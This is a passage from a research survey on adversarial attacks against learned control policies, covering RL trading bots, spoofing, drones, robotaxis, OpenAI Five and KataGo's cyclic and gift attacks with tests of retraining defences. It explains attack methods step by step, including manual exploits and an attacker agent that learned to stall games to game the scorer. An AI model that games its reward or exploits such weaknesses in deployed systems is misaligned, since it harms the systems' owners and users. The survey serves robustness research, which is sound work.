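The cost of the attack is also uncertain. Ataiefard and Hemmati call it cheap because the attacker loses a smaller percentage than the victim, but the percentages seem to have different bases. The victim's is a share of the profit it would have made, and the attacker's is a share of its starting budget. If a victim with a budget of 100 would have earned 10, a 67% fall in profit costs it 6.70, while an attacker that loses 40% of an equal budget loses 40. On that reading, the attack makes sense only for someone who gains elsewhere, such as a competitor. The industrial partner's program is the closest to a deployed system in any of these studies, though its design is confidential. It lost the smallest share of its returns and cost the attacker the most.

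*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies* (Faghan, Piazza and colleagues, 2020) sets out a threat model for deep reinforcement learning traders, a list of the places where an attacker could interfere and what each would require. The trader receives data from exchanges, market indicators and social media. An intruder on the connection could alter or delay these data, but the trader's accounts are harder to reach. The threat model also includes an attacker who only observes the victim and trains a replica of it.

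Faghan and colleagues simulated an intruder who knew the victims' network weights and altered or delayed the data before it reached them, which is a form of observation perturbation. The two victims traded on recorded prices, one on minute-by-minute prices of Russian shares and the other through TensorTrade, an open-source framework that they say people use for live trading. The attacks lowered the victims' rewards compared with undisturbed runs. The simulations could not have tested an attacker who trades, because recorded prices don't respond to orders. The threat model is broader than the experiments, since a misleading post or an order placed to influence the victim would travel through the same channels without any intrusion.

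### Spoofing

*Spoofing* is placing orders that a trader intends to cancel, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. A spoofer who wants to sell at a high price places large buy orders slightly below the best current offer. Others see strong demand and raise their prices. The spoofer then sells at the raised price and cancels the buy orders before anyone can fill them. The United States outlawed the practice in 2010.

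Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, built a simulated market to measure its effect. Neither type of trader in it is a neural network. One type ignores the order book and prices its orders from its own estimate of what the security is worth. The other type also studies recent orders to estimate the chance that an order at a given price will go through. For a seller considering price $P$, that estimate is

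$$f(P) = \frac{T + B}{T + B + R},$$

where $T$ counts recent sell orders at $P$ or more that found a buyer, $B$ counts buy orders at $P$ or more, and $R$ counts sell orders at $P$ or less that failed. The seller picks the price with the best expected gain. Suppose $T = 4$, $B = 2$ and $R = 6$, which gives a 50% chance of selling. If a spoofer adds 12 buy orders at $P$ or above, the estimate rises to 18/24, or 75%, and the seller has reason to ask for more.

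The spoofer kept an order for 200 units just behind the best genuine buy order and moved it whenever that order changed. Wang and Wellman assumed that the spoofer could react instantly, so nobody filled the false order. For each setting, they ran 20,000 pairs of simulations, one with the spoofer and one without, with the same traders, arrival times and valuations in both. In every market that included traders who used the order book, prices rose after the spoofer arrived. Those traders lost money, and some of it went to the traders who ignored the order book.

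Spoofing added little profit. Wang and Wellman tested a spoofer that bought low, waited and sold at a higher price, both with and without false orders during the wait. With 28 other traders, it earned an average of 206.1 with spoofing and 201.8 without. With 65 traders, the figures were 50.5 and 46.3. Nearly all the profit came from the trading plan itself, which a comparison with a market without the spoofer would not have shown.

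Traders who ignore the order book can't be deceived directly, just as the blinded runner couldn't be deceived by the blocker on the floor. But like the runner, they lose information that helps when there is no attacker. In most of the markets without a spoofer, reading the order book was worthwhile. When Wang and Wellman let the traders choose their strategies again with the spoofer present, fewer used the order book. In most settings, though, some still found the information too useful to give up, so the market remained vulnerable to spoofing. The same trade-off applies to a deep network trained on order-book data, but this model doesn't show how badly such a network would be misled.

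### Market makers trained against a hostile market

A *market maker* continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between its two prices. Its main risk is holding a large stock when the price moves against it. Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained market makers against an opponent that tries to exploit this. They used a standard mathematical model in which the price follows

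$$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + b_n\,\Delta t + \sigma W_n ,$$

where $b_n$ is the drift, or the direction in which the price tends to move, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, and $\sigma W_n$ is random noise. At each step the opponent chose the drift within fixed limits, together with two numbers that determine how readily other traders accept the market maker's offers. It learned to push the price down whenever the market maker held stock and up whenever it owed stock.

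Spooner and Savani then tested the market makers in an ordinary market with no drift. One trained in that market ended with an average wealth of 67.0 and a standard deviation of 12.0. One trained against the opponent averaged 65.1, about 3% less, but its standard deviation was only 6.7, a little over half as large. Training against an opponent that controlled only how readily others traded, and not the drift, brought no such benefit.

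The opponent represents the whole market, since no single trader can set the drift. It could see the market maker's stock, which a real competitor would have to guess. The market makers used simple polynomial formulas of time and stock instead of deep networks. *Robust Market Making* (2025) uses the same setup with a deep learning algorithm. After training, Spooner and Savani ran a check that is rare in this literature. They fixed each side in turn and trained the other against it, and neither changed its strategy. This is a rough test of exploitability, since training can fail to find a better strategy even when one exists.

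### Drones with nets

Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained three drones carrying nets to catch a fourth that tries to escape. Their simulator models the flight of a quadrotor in detail, down to thrust and rotation commands. All four drones can manoeuvre equally well. The escaping drone controls only its own flight, and the arena has no obstacles.

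Both sides learned by a form of self-play that keeps a pool of frozen past opponents. Half the training rounds were against the latest opponent. For the other half, opponents were drawn from the pool with a weight of $(1-x)^2$, where $x$ is the learner's score against that opponent. An opponent against which the learner scores 0.5 is therefore drawn 25 times as often as one against which it scores 0.9. Gavin and Bronz compared pursuers trained this way with pursuers trained only against the latest evader and pursuers trained only against a scripted one. Each figure comes from 10,000 rounds.

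| Pursuers trained against | Scripted evader caught | Strongest learned evader caught | Pursuer crashes against the strongest evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted evader only | 65% | 3.5% | 84% |
| Latest evader only | 69% | 22.5% | 32% |
| Pool of past evaders | 88% | 88% | 8% |

The top row shows how badly a learned controller can fail against an opponent unlike those it trained against. The pursuers mostly crashed, although the evader had not trained to exploit them specifically. This evader also flew far better than the scripted one, which explains some of the failure.

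The study did not measure exploitability, so the bottom row is less reassuring than it looks. Measuring it would have required freezing the finished pursuers and training a new evader against them. This would have been practical, since training both sides from scratch took five and a half hours on one machine. Gavin and Bronz also protected the pursuers in ways that a real opponent would not. Evaders soon learned to fly close to the walls, because the pursuers tended to avoid the risk of leaving the arena, and Gavin and Bronz then penalised evaders for doing so. They also gave evaders no reward for making a pursuer crash, to encourage a proper chase. The runner in the robot experiments had the same gap in its training, since its practice partners got no reward for stopping it from the floor.

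Every drone received exact positions and velocities, and the study did not cover finding or tracking the target. The victims are therefore research prototypes, although Gavin and Bronz plan to move them to real aircraft.

### Industrial plants and their networks

No comparable attack on a learned industrial controller has turned up. The closest study in subject is *Baiting AI* by Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), who built a small liquid-mixing plant, of the kind found in water treatment, from real industrial hardware. They trained an attacker to degrade the process slowly while neural networks watched for intrusions. The detectors missed more attacks than before, but the attacker was already inside the plant's network, and it evaded detectors rather than exploiting a learned controller. They measured how often the detectors failed, which is not a measure of exploitability.

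Learned defenders of computer networks are better candidates because they are built to face intruders. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) found that, in simulated networks, attackers trained against existing defenders lowered the defenders' reward significantly more than attackers following fixed rules did. The fixed attackers are the baseline, so the difference is a lower bound on how far a defender's reward can fall below its ordinary test results.

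Such training takes much longer in more realistic tests. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026) evaluated learned defenders of industrial systems in an emulation. The attackers followed three fixed strategies, one of which switches to another route when the defender resets a component. Running 20 episodes of 100 steps each against one attacker took about 17 hours. At that speed, training the blocker from the robot experiment for its 20 million steps would take about 19 years on one machine. Testers therefore often have to choose between a realistic environment and a well-trained attacker.

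### What simulation cannot settle

Most of these victims, like the simulated robots, received exact information about their opponents. Sensor noise might make an attack fail if it depends on a precise position, but it also makes the victim more likely to misjudge an unfamiliar opponent. Gavin and Bronz warn that their drones may behave differently outside the simulator because of noise and physical effects it leaves out.

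A deployed policy also rarely acts without other safeguards. Fan and colleagues describe earlier driving research that adds a separate layer to assess the risk of each action before the car carries it out. A trading firm can similarly cap its positions and losses. The attacks studied here targeted policies without such safeguards, so the results may overstate the damage an attacker could do. However, a safety layer can also give an attacker something new to exploit. If it prevents crashes by stopping the car whenever another vehicle comes too close, an attacker can easily stop the car by driving up to it.

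Detection plays little part in these simulations, except in the attack on the mixing plant. A car that keeps swerving at the same company's vehicles will appear on their cameras, and an exchange records which account placed each order. But identifying the attacker may not be enough. Wang and Wellman note that spoofing persists partly because a trader's intent is hard to prove, and honest traders cancel orders too.

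Simulated attackers also face no police or courts. Srinivasan and colleagues' attacker earns half a point for a crash that wrecks both cars, which could kill a human driver or send them to prison. Behzadan and Munir suggest recording the damage to the attacker's own car to measure how much an attack harms the attacker, and a researcher could similarly subtract a penalty for prosecution from the attacker's score. The researcher would have to guess the size of that penalty and set it differently for a regulated trading firm that could lose its licence than for someone flying a hostile drone from across a border.

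## What has been observed in deployed systems

Simulated attackers face no financial or legal consequences, so it helps to look at what people have done to systems in real use. Driving is the most visible use of learned policies among strangers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was open to riders in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

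### How much of the driving is reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is one stage of Waymo's training. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driving software practises in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. The company also trains it on real driving. A separate network, the critic, identifies poor driving in the fleet's recordings, and the software learns from improved versions of those moments. The resulting networks are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour and installs those. Waymo gives no figure for how much of the behaviour comes from reinforcement learning and how much from recorded driving.

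Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate safety system in the car that checks every path the learned driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. This system is also partly learned, and reinforcement learning is among its techniques. The victims in the driving simulations had no such check. Waymo's simulated traffic reacts to the car and includes potential collisions and unusual behaviour, but neither post mentions simulated road users trained to make the car fail.

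Waymo releases a new version only after simulation tests and a safety review, so an attacker faces a policy that stays fixed until the next release. In November 2026, California regulators banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company then suspended interstate driving nationwide and issued a recall, which it handled with a software update. The police weren't trying to fool the car, but even after more than 200 million driverless miles, other vehicles could still create a situation it handled badly.

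Tesla also combines imitation with reinforcement learning. Tesla's *Article 39* describes the core of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. The release notes for version 14.3, which Electrek reproduces, list an upgraded reinforcement learning stage. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the company began offering rides without safety monitors in a few of its Austin robotaxis.

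These proportions should matter little to an attacker, because a frozen policy is equally convenient to attack whether it came from reinforcement learning, imitation or hand-written rules. The training method has more effect on what kind of mistakes the victim makes and how hard they are to find.

The driving record of robotaxis provides little evidence about trading or drones. It can't show how far learned policies already execute trades or fly among hostile aircraft.

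In four cases, people found and used weaknesses in automated systems outside the laboratory. None is a confirmed malicious use of a trained adversarial policy, but four cases are too few to rule out that someone has tried one.

| Victim | Deep reinforcement learning? | How people found the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Go programs | Yes | They studied the games of a trained attacker |
| OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2 | Yes, with some hand-written parts | They experimented during a public trial |
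| Timber Hill's share-trading program | No, its rules were written in advance | They watched its orders and trades |
| Robotaxis | In part | They stood in the way or put things on the car |

### Beating Go programs by hand

The attacker that discovered the cyclic attack had access to KataGo's network and a large computing budget. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, was able to use the attack without either. After studying the attacker's games, Pelrine played unaided on the public Go server KGS, under ordinary conditions for human players, against JBXKata005. This bot was a customised KataGo with no connection to the researchers, and was the strongest on the server at the time.

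Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. With so few games, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 68% to nearly 100%. Pelrine then gave the bot head starts of three, five and nine stones and won each time. A human professional with a nine-stone head start would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

A person can carry out the attack with some skill and no computer calculation. The player has to make the capture of the ring unavoidable before the bot detects the danger, and needs enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine had the small bait group in place by move 38, although the bot's extra stones surrounded it from the start. By move 141 the outer encirclement was complete but full of gaps, and the bot could easily have saved its ring. It did not, and by move 227 it had lost the ring and resigned.

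Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions per move. Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, so it doesn't depend on one expert's talent or one program's settings.

Finding this attack took a lot of computation, but someone who understands Go well can learn to use it from game records alone. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could develop an attack on an open-source system and then use it on one whose network is private. This works in Go because the attack is a plan that a person can understand and adapt to new positions. An attack that depends on exact joint angles or split-second timing would be harder to carry out by hand.

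The trained attacker also played publicly on KGS for a month. Its opponents included other people's bots, and the games confirmed that the cyclic attack works in normal play. This is the closest any of the four cases comes to an adversarial policy operating freely among deployed systems, but the researchers ran it openly and only games were at stake.

### OpenAI Five's public trial

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system trained by self-play, with 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. On 13 April 2019, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none.

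Five days later, OpenAI let the public play against the program. OpenAI (2019) said it wanted to learn how exploitable the program was. It already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier bot for one-against-one games. Between 18 and 21 April, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games and won 42. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* adds that OpenAI had switched off the program's learning, so every team faced the same policy.

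The resulting win rate of 99.4% slightly overstates OpenAI Five's strength, because Berner and colleagues counted a game as a win if the human team abandoned it. Abandoned games account for 3,140 of the 7,215 wins. OpenAI Five lost 1.0% of the remaining 4,117 games, but that loss rate is probably too high, since teams often quit because they were losing.

The losses were also unevenly spread. Only 29 teams won any games, and one of them won ten in a row. Luck can't explain that streak, because the average team won about one game in 170. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 tries.

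ONE Esports, a gaming news site, describes how the team beat OpenAI Five. The program relied heavily on large battles, so the players avoided them and pushed along separate routes. They also stopped the program's creeps from reaching their base, where its heroes then made little progress because buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are near. The program handled invisibility poorly, so the players used it to escape ambushes and to attack buildings before running away. They had also bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and once the Ancient was exposed they could destroy it before the program reacted.

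Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that players had worked together to catalogue every weakness and that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-programmed bots, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The ten wins don't contradict him, because the winning strategy wasn't easy to execute. Of the 115 players who beat the program, 63% held the game's highest rank. But the 3,164 teams that never won are little evidence that a deployed policy is safe against skilled opponents. The players who could carry out the strategy won with it repeatedly, and they had found it within four days.

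It is harder to tell whether the ten-win team exploited OpenAI Five or simply played better. Clear evidence of exploitation would be that team losing to another team that OpenAI Five could beat, but the trial didn't match human teams against each other. The team's tactics do suggest exploitation, since they concentrated on things the program did badly.

Some of the weakness may also lie outside the learned policy. Hand-written rules set the order in which heroes bought items and controlled the courier that carries them. Brockman called these scripted parts a clear weakness that training wouldn't change, but thought the program could learn to deal with invisibility. Berner and colleagues later trained a new version from scratch that beat the old one in more than 98% of games. That result measures strength against OpenAI Five's own style of play, so it doesn't show whether the ten-win strategy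 would have failed.

The trial tested the system against people playing by hand. The teams played 7,257 games in total, far too few to train an attacker of the kind that beat KataGo, and nobody outside OpenAI had a copy of the system to practise on. The system's 42 losses are therefore a lower bound on how many games a better-equipped attacker could have won.

### Two day traders and a pricing program

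Timber Hill's trading program used no neural network and no learning, but it is a useful analogy because it responded to other traders in a fixed way, real money was at stake, and a court examined what happened in detail. The Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment, *HR-2012-00919-A* (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), calls the two day traders A and B. They didn't know each other and discovered the same weakness independently.

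The program was a market maker on the Oslo stock exchange. After each trade it moved both its buying and selling prices, regardless of how many shares had changed hands. The traders noticed this by watching its orders. They guessed that a computer was on the other side, and their trade confirmations named Timber Hill as the counterparty.

A trader would buy a large block of shares, make several small purchases to push the price up, then sell everything back to the program. The following prices are invented to show the arithmetic.

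| Trader's action | Price per share | Program then buys at | Program then sells at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 100 | 101 |
| Buys 1,000 shares | 101 | 101 | 102 |
| Buys 10 | 102 | 102 | 103 |
| Buys 10 | 103 | 103 | 104 |
| Buys 10 | 104 | 104 | 105 |
| Sells 500 | 104 | 103 | 104 |
| Sells 530 | 103 | 102 | 103 |

The trader pays 104,090 for the shares and gets 106,590 back, a profit of 2,500. The trick worked because a purchase of ten shares moved the price as far as a purchase of 1,000. It also worked in reverse, starting with a large sale. The shares had to be thinly traded and the sequence finished within minutes, or other traders might interfere. The two men sometimes lost money.

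Prosecutors charged B with 42 instances between November 2007 and March 2008, and A with 30 between January and March 2008. B made 243,000 kroner and A 156,442, before brokerage fees. The exchange's surveillance system raised several automatic alarms, and staff were discussing the pattern as early as December 2007. On 14 March 2008 the swings in one share became so large that the exchange halted trading in it. Although the exchange had detected the pattern, B's last charged trades came more than two weeks after the halt.

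In 2010 the Oslo district court convicted both men of market manipulation, gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days, and confiscated part of their gains. The appeal court acquitted them in 2011. The prosecution appealed, and in 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

All five judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the law because they gave misleading signals about demand and produced artificial prices. But the majority held that the law had an unwritten exception for conduct it was never meant to punish. Judge Webster wrote the leading opinion and reached her conclusion with some doubt. She noted that expert witnesses and others in the market considered the trades acceptable. The men had traded openly and given no false information, and their small trades did little harm to the wider market. They had also removed an inefficiency,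 because Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in this way.

Webster also argued more generally that a firm using automated trading may reasonably choose a simple program and accept losses to opponents who work it out, because a better program might cost more than the losses. She was reluctant to threaten other investors with punishment for adapting to a pre-programmed pattern.

Judge Tønder's dissent comes closest to the problem of frozen policies. He argued that a human trader would soon notice the constant losses from such pricing and stop, but the program could not correct itself unless the people responsible for it noticed, which was why the traders could continue for months. In his view, their only purpose was to profit from artificial prices they had created, and they should have reported the flaw to the financial regulator. He also doubted that only Timber Hill was harmed, since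 the head of derivatives at another bank had contacted the exchange several times and price swings in one of the shares had affected that bank's products.

Two people with ordinary internet brokerage accounts worked out how a fixed program responded and profited from it, without special access or training runs. The case does not show how often learned policies have such weaknesses. A rule that moves the price by the same step after every trade is easy to spot by eye, but a neural network's mistakes may take far more searching to find. A divided court decided the case on its own facts under Norwegian law, so an attacker elsewhere could not rely on the judgment.

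### Stopping robotaxis

In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel published a video showing that a traffic cone on the bonnet of a robotaxi disables it. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, reports that the group was protesting against the planned expansion of Waymo's and Cruise's services and told people to choose empty cars. Cruise said the pranksters had little impact on its fleet.

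Other people have obstructed robot taxis with their own bodies. The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* describes laughing cyclists who held up a Waymo car carrying one of the newspaper's reporters by weaving in and out of the lane ahead. In another incident, a man stepped in front of a car and made advances to the passenger while the car was stopped in the street. Waymo told the newspaper that harassment and attempts to get into its cars during a ride are "extremely rare", but didn't give a number.

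The cars in these incidents were developed partly with reinforcement learning, but the incidents are poor evidence about its weaknesses. Any responsible driver stops for a pedestrian, and Waymo's safety checker should block a path that would hit one even if the learned driver proposed it. A human driver could also get out and remove a cone from the bonnet, which no driving policy can do. The protesters and pranksters mostly exploited the absence of a person in the car, together with the near certainty that the car would wait.

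In the junction game, a controller that always waits invites others to take advantage of it. Waymo has since made its cars less passive. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, describes cars that change lanes briskly and pull away from junctions without waiting their turn. Chris Ludwick, a product manager at the company, told her that Waymo had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that it needed to do so to expand in San Francisco. He didn't mention harassment, so the change isn't evidence that Waymo was defending against hostile road users.

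Greater assertiveness may help against a driver who pushes in at a junction, but it can also surprise pedestrians. One told Bindley that a Waymo car began accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. Even a more assertive car still has to stop for someone who stands in front of it.

Stopping can also put the passenger at risk. At a red light, a man tried to get into an occupied Waymo car and briefly showed what looked like a knife. The passenger wished someone could have driven the car away. Passengers can ask to pull over or change the destination, but Waymo's support staff can't choose the car's route. Deployers that treat stopping as the safe response have to consider attackers who want to keep the car in place.

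In one widely reported prank, fifty people ordered Waymo cars to the same dead-end street at the same time, and the company disabled rides until the next morning, according to Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered*. Each person did something an ordinary customer may do. The prank targeted the booking system rather than the driving policy, so better driving would not have helped.

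### Why the public record is uneven

These cases became public for different reasons. Wang and colleagues published their attack because they had set out to find one. OpenAI invited people to beat its program and counted the results. Safe Street Rebel wanted as many people as possible to see its video. Two traders quietly made money at Timber Hill's expense for months before the exchange's alarms and a prosecution made the losses public.

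Someone who profits from a weakness has good reason to keep it secret, because the owner would fix it if they knew about it. The owner may also stay silent to avoid attracting imitators or worrying customers. Some owners may never find out, because a trading program loses money on some days anyway, and hard braking provoked by another driver may leave much the same record as hard braking in ordinary traffic.

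Pranks and protests, which tend to do little damage, are more likely to be publicised than attacks for profit. Counting news reports would therefore exaggerate how often attackers merely want attention, and could miss the damaging attacks entirely. A system can also be easy to exploit even if no attacks on it have been reported, as KataGo was during years of public use.

Of the four cases, only OpenAI's trial has a full count of attempts and failures. For robotaxis, "extremely rare" could still mean many incidents. If an incident occurred on one ride in 10,000, Waymo's passengers in California would have experienced it about 150 times in September 2026.

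## Tests of defences built into training

An owner who learns of an adversarial policy can train the victim against it. This usually stops that particular policy, but an attacker can respond by training a new one. For example, the rock-paper-scissors player from the theory section plays rock half the time, so its attacker always plays paper. If the owner trains the player against that attacker for long enough, it will always play scissors. It will then beat the old attacker every round but lose every round to a new attacker that always plays rock, so its exploitability will have risen from 0.3 to 1.

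A defence therefore counts only if it survives an *adaptive attack*, a new attack developed against the defended victim. The test attacker should have at least as much access and computing budget as a real attacker might have.

Few defences are perfect, so it helps to measure how far each one gets. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues test three defences for Go programs and propose several measures. They call a program *human-robust* if nobody could consistently improve its results by letting a person of ordinary skill take over at well-chosen moments. KataGo fails this test whenever it loses a ring of stones that an amateur would have saved. *Training-compute robustness* is the least computation anyone would need to train a successful attacker:

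$$K_p(\pi_\nu) = \min_{\pi_\alpha} \{\, C(\pi_\alpha) : \pi_\alpha \text{ wins at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games against } \pi_\nu \,\}.$$

Here $C(\pi_\alpha)$ is the computation used to train the attacker, which is not allowed to use more computation per move than the victim. Every successful attack sets an upper limit on $K_p$. When an attack fails, $K_p$ may still be lower than the computation spent on it, because another method might need less. If the attacker has the victim's weights, $K_{0.5}$ is zero, since a copy of the victim wins half its games against the original without any training.

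The last measure, *inference-compute robustness*, is how quickly the victim's results improve with more search. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the victim improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the victim needs more search to beat a weak attacker than to beat its own copy, search is not correcting the mistake efficiently.

### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner from You Shall Not Pass in two ways. One runner practised only against an attacker, a blocker that lies on the ground. The other faced either this attacker or a normal blocker, chosen at random at the start of each round. This attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10% against both runners.

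The runner trained only against the attacker lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Training against both opponents largely prevented this, but the normal blocker still won 57% of rounds against the runner trained this way, compared with just under half against the original. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner relied on cues that are useful against normal opponents but easy to manipulate, so a runner that stops using them plays worse against normal opponents.

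Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack against each retrained runner. The new attackers won at least as often as the first attacker had won against the original runner, and they also beat the original runner. They still lay on the ground, but now tripped the runner. The researchers take this as a sign that retraining protects against attacks that work by confusion, although it did not make the runner lose less often to newly trained attackers.

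The test used a single round of retraining in one game, with a runner that was not very good to begin with. A stronger runner, or more rounds, might do better.

### KataGo's practice positions

KataGo's developers began training against the cyclic attack in December 2022. They wrote out board positions based on the attacker's games and started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from them, which gave the network practice with ring-shaped groups at risk of capture. Go players online found other arrangements that fooled KataGo, and as the developers added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

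The networks trained this way defended well against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained that attacker further against KataGo's network of May 2023, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues attacked the network of December 2023, which had received more than twice as much of this training. To encourage exploration, they started one attacker from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to make rings. The new attacker exploited a different weakness, using what they call the *gift attack*, and won 91% of games at 512 visits. They estimate that the network is superhuman at 64 visits or more. Training the attacker took 6% as much computation as training the network.

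In the gift attack, KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two of its stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the *superko* rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier board position. The attacker has arranged the board so that this failed exchange brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under superko rules and one of its inputs marks the moves they forbid. The gift would have gained KataGo nothing in any case, and a human player would not offer it.

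A second attacker started its training from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. It still used rings, and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that fewer kinds of ring fooled KataGo after its extra training, so the attacker had to be more precise.

In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training data. By May the gift attacker's win rate had dropped from 91% to zero in 200 games, and the ring attacker's had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker against the May 2024 network, starting from the same May 2023 attacker as before. It learned to use larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. This took 293 V100 GPU-days of further training, and the attacker was still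 improving when they stopped.

By then KataGo had been training on ring positions for about 17 months. Each time the developers fixed the known weaknesses, a new attack succeeded, but KataGo had become harder to beat. The original cyclic attacker had won 72% of its games against the original KataGo even at 10 million visits, while the later attackers' win rates had already fallen noticeably at 65,536 visits.

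Some of the newer attacks are also harder for people to copy. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page on the project's website, shows Pelrine beating the December 2023 network by hand, but KataGo played without search. The page describes the method as difficult for humans to learn because it requires more precision as KataGo searches more.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers train mainly for playing strength and devote only a tiny share of games to defence. Tseng and colleagues tried a more determined defence, training the original KataGo and the original cyclic attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could resist the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

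KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it kept its defences against earlier attackers. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the attackers played very weak Go.

The ninth round, like the others, ended with the attacker's turn, so its attacker had trained against the final KataGo. The researchers also trained two new attackers that had never played the intermediate versions. One started from the early stage that had led to the gift attack, and the other from the original cyclic attacker. All three attackers ended up using rings. The table shows how often each beat the final KataGo.

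| Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the nine rounds | – | 59% | 42% |
| Fresh, from the early stage | 81% | 4% | – |
| Fresh, from the original cyclic attacker | 91% | 5% | – |

Nine rounds of defence had not made KataGo harder to attack at low search. The first fresh attacker used less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo. After 500 GPU-days, it was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits. The original cyclic attacker had taken longer to reach that level against the undefended program.

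At 4,096 visits, the attacker from the nine rounds won 59% of its games against KataGo, while the two fresh attackers won 4% and 5%. A tester who had trained only the fresh attackers might have concluded that the defence worked whenever KataGo searched enough.

None of the three attackers had trained against KataGo at more than 512 visits, so it is unclear why only one could beat it at higher visit counts. That attacker had used much more computation, 26% as much as the victim, but its starting point or luck may also have mattered. A tester could not have relied on the learning curves either. Both fresh attackers had stopped improving by the end, but the original cyclic attacker had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits.

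An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Partway through its training, the gift attacker learned to prolong games with repeated captures until they reached the move limit. The training program then scored the unfinished board, which could give the attacker a win it would not have earned in a complete game. At one point 59% of games ended this way. Counting them as losses cut the share to 22%, and only a penalty larger than that for any ordinary loss brought it to zero. If the researchers had not noticed, they might have used their training budget on an attacker that learned to stall, then credited the defence when the attack failed.

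The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With both programs at 4,096 visits, the original version won 66% of games against the defended one. Tseng and colleagues had expected some loss, since they prioritised security over strength. A perfect Go player would be both secure and strong, but a network of limited size and training may have to trade one for the other.

### Why known attacks are cheaper to stop

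Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 it took to train KataGo to resist them. The defender's task is easier because KataGo already plays excellent Go and only has to learn the answer to one trick, which comes up in every game against the attacker. The attacker has to find a new trick against an opponent that beats it nearly every time, and its training games take more compute as KataGo searches more.

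This ratio favours an owner who sees each attack as it appears and can retrain immediately. The owner of a frozen policy, however, has to prepare for attacks that nobody has used yet, which means finding them first and training both the attackers and the defender. In this experiment, training the attackers took most of the budget, and their slow progress limited how many attacks KataGo could learn from.

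Learning to resist a few attacks did not teach KataGo to resist the rest. If it had, the work would still have been worthwhile. The attackers varied the size of the inner group and the way the ring formed around it, and each variation was enough to defeat a network that had learned to handle the previous ones. In the last round they settled on a small diamond of stones that KataGo surrounded with a square. Human players see all these attacks as the same trick, and someone who knows how to beat one can almost certainly beat the others by capturing the small group inside the ring in time.

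Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could train against far more attacks if finding them took less compute, or that better learning methods might generalise from a few. Since defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, they think a large enough collection might eventually cover every attack that matters, though their experiments do not show how large it would have to be.

### Changing the network

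If KataGo fails to generalise because of how its network processes the board, a different kind of network might succeed. David Wu suspects that KataGo's convolutional network counts a ring's liberties twice. A *transformer* can compare distant parts of the board directly, so it does not need to pass a count from stone to stone.

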